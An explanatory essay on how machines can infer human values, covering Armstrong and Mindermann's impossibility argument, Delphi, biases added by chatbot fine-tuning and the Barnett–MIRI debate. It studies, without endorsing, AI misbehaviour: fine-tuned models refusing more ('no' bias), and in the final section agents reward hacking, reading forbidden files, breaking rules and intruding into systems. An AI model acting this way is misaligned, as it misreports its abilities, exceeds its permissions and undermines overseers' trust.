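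The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a complete account of a person would have to include the size of every such effect. They also point out that Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices in a gamble are rational and sometimes change their minds. These are reasonable grounds. Their observation that nobody has found a simple method in thousands of years of trying is weaker evidence. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the third step still implies that a machine has little basis for distinguishing what people want from the exact opposite.

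Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the "no wants" explanation, which runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would rule out the three standard false explanations but not others that divide the complexity more evenly.

### What psychology could add

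People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree in their inferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which behaviour expresses a person's values and which is error.

Moral psychology could help supply these assumptions. The assumption that people usually act sensibly in pursuit of their goals is enough to rule out the possibility that Ana wants to get soaked. Findings about what people commonly want, such as comfort, company and a good reputation, would make some reward functions more likely than others. Research on biases would show which mistakes to expect, so the machine would read a late paper as a sign of bad planning. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie's work on how people infer intentions could also be useful, since it describes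 assumptions that observers actually make.

A machine could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. If she judged her chances from the cards, she expected to win, so she wants the money. If she judged them from Bob's confident manner, she expected to lose, so she wants to flatter him. Knowing how she judged her chances would therefore reveal her motive, which the call alone does not. But an observer who looked inside Alice's brain would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. Reverse-engineering the brain might therefore help a machine interpret behaviour, even if nobody used the results to design the machine.

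However, psychology can supply only part of a normative assumption. Suppose someone vows to give up dessert and then eats some. Researchers can find out how often people regret the dessert and how often they regret the vow, but whether a machine should favour the vow or the later choice is still a question about values.

A machine that has the right explanation of a person's behaviour can still be unsafe. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a machine knew what a person wanted and that the person often chose badly, it could serve those wants best by taking the choices away. Their mathematics has no separate term for a person's right to run their own life. If people value making their own decisions, including bad ones, the reward function has to include that.

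### Learning people's errors from data

Nobody knows all the biases that people have, so Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn them from examples. They simulated 12 kinds of agent that moved around small grids to reach rewarding squares and avoid harmful ones. One was perfectly rational. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and half of the 12 also chose partly at random. A neural network had to learn how each kind of agent planned, then work out which squares that agent valued. The researchers scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the values that method inferred.

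| What the machine assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 80% |
| Nothing fixed, but the true rewards are known for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples | 90% |
| Nothing fixed, but the agent is probably close to rational | 86% |
| Nothing about how rational the agent is | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. Without any assumption about how rational the agents were, the machine learned almost nothing about what they valued. Assuming only that the agents were roughly competent raised its score to 86%, so a machine may not need a detailed theory of human error to get most of the benefit.

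Learning the biases was less successful than the table suggests, because the network was an inaccurate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed rationality, the score for the perfectly rational agent rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact planner also scored 96% or more for most of the biased agents that did not act at random, even though it wrongly assumed they were rational. It failed badly with some of the others, including two that sometimes chose at random, for which it scored only 9%. A biased agent in these simple grids usually still reached the best square, which made its goal obvious in a way that real-life behaviour rarely does.

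Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists know about bias. Their experiment used no human data and assumed that an agent has the same biases in every task. They doubt this is true of people, who may be overconfident about money and timid about their health.

A follow-up, *Human irrationality* (2021), argues that mistakes can be informative. In one of its examples, an agent stands near a dangerous hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which reward it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. If the observer had considered both preferences equally likely, that choice would tell them everything about which one the agent has. This works only if the observer knows that the agent is over-optimistic, which again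 makes knowledge of human psychology valuable.

### What text contains that behaviour does not

Language models learned about human values from text, which researchers working on inverse reinforcement learning did not anticipate. People write down what they wanted, what they regret and which of their acts were mistakes. A novel may describe a character who drinks too much and is ashamed the next morning. Text therefore contains many of the normative assumptions that a record of behaviour lacks.

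Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies in principle, because writing is also behaviour. People who always wrote the opposite of what they wanted could produce the same books. A model trained on text must in effect treat most people as meaning what they write, which is also a normative assumption, although a very plausible one.

Delphi, the program released in 2021 that judged when killing a bear is wrong, shows how much a model can learn about people's moral judgements from text. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They took a language model already trained on general text and common-sense questions, then trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgements. Its verdicts on new situations matched people's 92.8% of the time, and 86.9% of the time when it was trained on only a thousandth of the examples.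 Delphi presumably needed so few because the original model had already learned a lot about morality from text.

GPT-4, which had no such moral training, scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that general training is not enough. But the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% after seeing some examples in its instructions, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliarity with the test's required style of answer. The score of 92.8% also measures agreement with the mostly educated, white Americans who supplied the training data, and agreement with other people could be lower.

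Some of Delphi's failures were prejudices. The researchers gave it 8,094 statements that various kinds of people have basic human rights, such as that poor people have the right to own property. It disagreed with 1.3% overall, but with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, the error rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi had apparently learned to distinguish how people are treated from how they should be treated, though not perfectly.

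Other failures occurred because Delphi lacked information about some cultures' norms. It correctly classed kissing someone on the cheek in greeting as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. It could also get questions wrong that almost everyone would find easy, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

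Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a new version of Delphi on people's judgements about questions the original had answered badly in a public demonstration, which reduced the errors about rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also combined Delphi with a program that breaks a situation into parts, applies ten general moral rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that contradicts the fewest of them. The second remedy brings back some of the explicit moral theory that learning from examples was supposed to make unnecessary.

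### Biases that training added

Chatbots receive further training on what people like and dislike in their answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that this training can make their moral judgement less like a person's. They compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set a moral rule against a better outcome.

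People tend to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm they cause by acting, a tendency psychologists call *omission bias*. The language models tested had a much stronger form of it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

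The models had another bias that people lack. They tended to answer "no" both to a question such as whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and to its reverse, whether to stay in the meeting instead of helping. Rewording a question in this way shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

To find the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the version trained as a chatbot had both biases strongly. The version trained only on text did not, and neither did Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments. In this case learning from text had not introduced the biases, and training on human approval probably had. A likely reason is that people rate one answer at a time, so a rater who sees a sensible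 "no" cannot know that the model would also answer "no" to the opposite question. The comparison covers one family of models from 2024, and newer chatbots may behave differently.

Maier told Dolan that developers should use methods from cognitive psychology to test models for inconsistent answers. This is a more modest use of psychology than building human drives into a machine, and it does not require a complete theory of moral judgement.

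Inconsistency also makes the models' moral competence hard to measure. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the models' choices. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences do not hold up. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas worded exactly as they had been for people, and separately tested whether the order and labels of the options affected the answers. The identical wording makes the comparison fair, but does not show whether a model would answer a reworded question the same way. The models also sometimes replied that they had no moral preferences, and the researchers then asked them to choose anyway. Such answers may be poor evidence of what a model would do when it is not being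 questioned.

### Barnett's argument about specifying values

Despite these faults, language models know far more about human values than many people once expected a machine to know before it became dangerous. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should change how hard people think it is to align AI. His argument is mainly about Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, who had often warned that human values are too complex to specify. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building but doesn't say that he wants her to be safe, and the genie throws her out of it.

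Barnett distinguishes three things that a machine might have:

- It might understand human values but keep the knowledge to itself or lie about it.
- It might give people a usable way of telling good outcomes from bad ones, which MIRI called solving the *value identification problem*.
- It might be motivated to bring about the good outcomes.

Barnett thought that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes nearly as well as an average person. For example, it gives a sensible answer when asked whether throwing a mother out of a building is a good way to save her. Barnett also expected later models to be good enough for engineers to use their answers as a measure of human values. On this view, the complexity of human values shows only that a machine must learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand.

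MIRI's side usually replies that the hard part was always the third item, getting a machine to act on what it understands. MIRI's 2017 research agenda points out that people know evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraception. Similarly, a machine could know exactly what its designers intended and have no motive to do it. Barnett agrees that understanding is not motivation and does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. But he cites talks and papers from before 2018 that treat specifying the right goal as a serious problem in its own right. In one, Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares attributed the flood to an instruction that left out other things Mickey cared about.

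Barnett has the stronger case in the historical dispute, at least on the evidence quoted. The more important question is whether a model's answers are good enough for a powerful machine to act on. A model that judges ordinary cases reliably can be a poor guide for a system that searches through unusual ones. Suppose a machine generates 1,000 plans, of which only 10 are acceptable, and screens them with a model that correctly classifies 93% of both acceptable and unacceptable plans. The model would approve about 9 acceptable plans and 69 unacceptable ones, so a machine that picked an approved plan at random would pick an unacceptable one 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a better model or a more cautious search would improve them, but the example shows why matching an average person's moral judgement may not be enough. People also consult one another, take their time and rarely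 consider thousands of strange plans.

Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement. That was fair for the systems of 2023, which mostly answered questions, but it is less clearly fair for a machine that can carry out plans on a large scale without anyone checking them.

### Knowing and acting

Recent tests of AI agents give direct evidence that a model can know what people want and still not do it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring software to get impossibly high scores without doing the task. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, and showed in other ways that they knew users did not want this, so ignorance of human values was not the cause.

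*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests built around this problem. Each test gives an agent a difficult task that it should clearly do by itself, and leaves a clue to an easy way of cheating. An agent that notices the clue is counted as cheating only if it uses it. In one test, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's ability, and a log file revealed the location of a colleague's designs. After seven checks had rejected its own attempts, the model wrote in its recorded reasoning that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at the file, but it opened the file in the next step.

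Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar behaviour in tests of hacking skill. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its case as an acceptable exception. AISI used another AI model to detect the cheating and warns that this method may have missed some cases.

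In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) began publishing cheating rates for the leading models. It also tests models privately for AI developers, but it pays for its public tests itself. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rate, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three models appear in both Gray Swan's results and CheatBench.

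| Model | Rate in Gray Swan's test | Overall rate in CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Opus 5.5 cheats much less than the other two models in both tests, but its rates and theirs differ considerably between the tests. How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the situation. In CheatBench, Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories, including creative writing and software engineering, but did so in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research. GPT-6 Sol cheated every time in creative writing and never in software engineering. These models do not seem to have one general level of honesty.

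All of these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and even the worst of them could presumably explain why reading a rival's answers is wrong. Yet the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test is nearly 80 times the lowest. The difference probably comes from how the companies trained their models after the initial training on text. Gray Swan says this kind of reward hacking often starts in training, where a model rewarded for passing a check may learn to skip the task itself. If that is right, companies can reduce cheating a lot by changing what they reward, without giving a model anything like human shame or sympathy.

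Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" to the task could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. They also found that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work, and that models that voiced suspicion of an honesty test did not cheat less. Davis's proposal to tell a machine which people's moral views to respect therefore requires a machine that follows such instructions more reliably than these models do.

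TechRadar quotes Gray Swan warning that a low rate can still lead to frequent cheating. An agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat each day, and a 0.8% chance of taking each one, would cheat at least once on 55% of days. Cheating can also have serious consequences. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, agents being evaluated with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then broke into a separate company's systems. Phan and colleagues list pursuit of a high score as a contributing factor.

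These tests measure conduct in a narrow range of situations. An agent that never copies answers might still flatter its users or harm people outside the conversation, and one that cheats at puzzles might be careful with medical records. Phan and colleagues stress that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. It might still take opportunities of a different kind.

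Researchers also cannot tell from the tests why a model cheated, for the same reason that they cannot tell from Ana's umbrella what she wants. Claude Opus 5 might have wanted a high score and written about honesty only because people usually do. It might have wanted to be honest but been bad at acting on it. Or it might have had no wants at all, only habits from training that led it to write about honesty in one step and search for answers in the next. Each explanation fits what it did, and each suggests a different remedy. Researchers can record every number in the model's network as it decides, which they cannot do with Ana. But they would still have to find out what the numbers represent, as with Alice's two ways of judging a poker hand.
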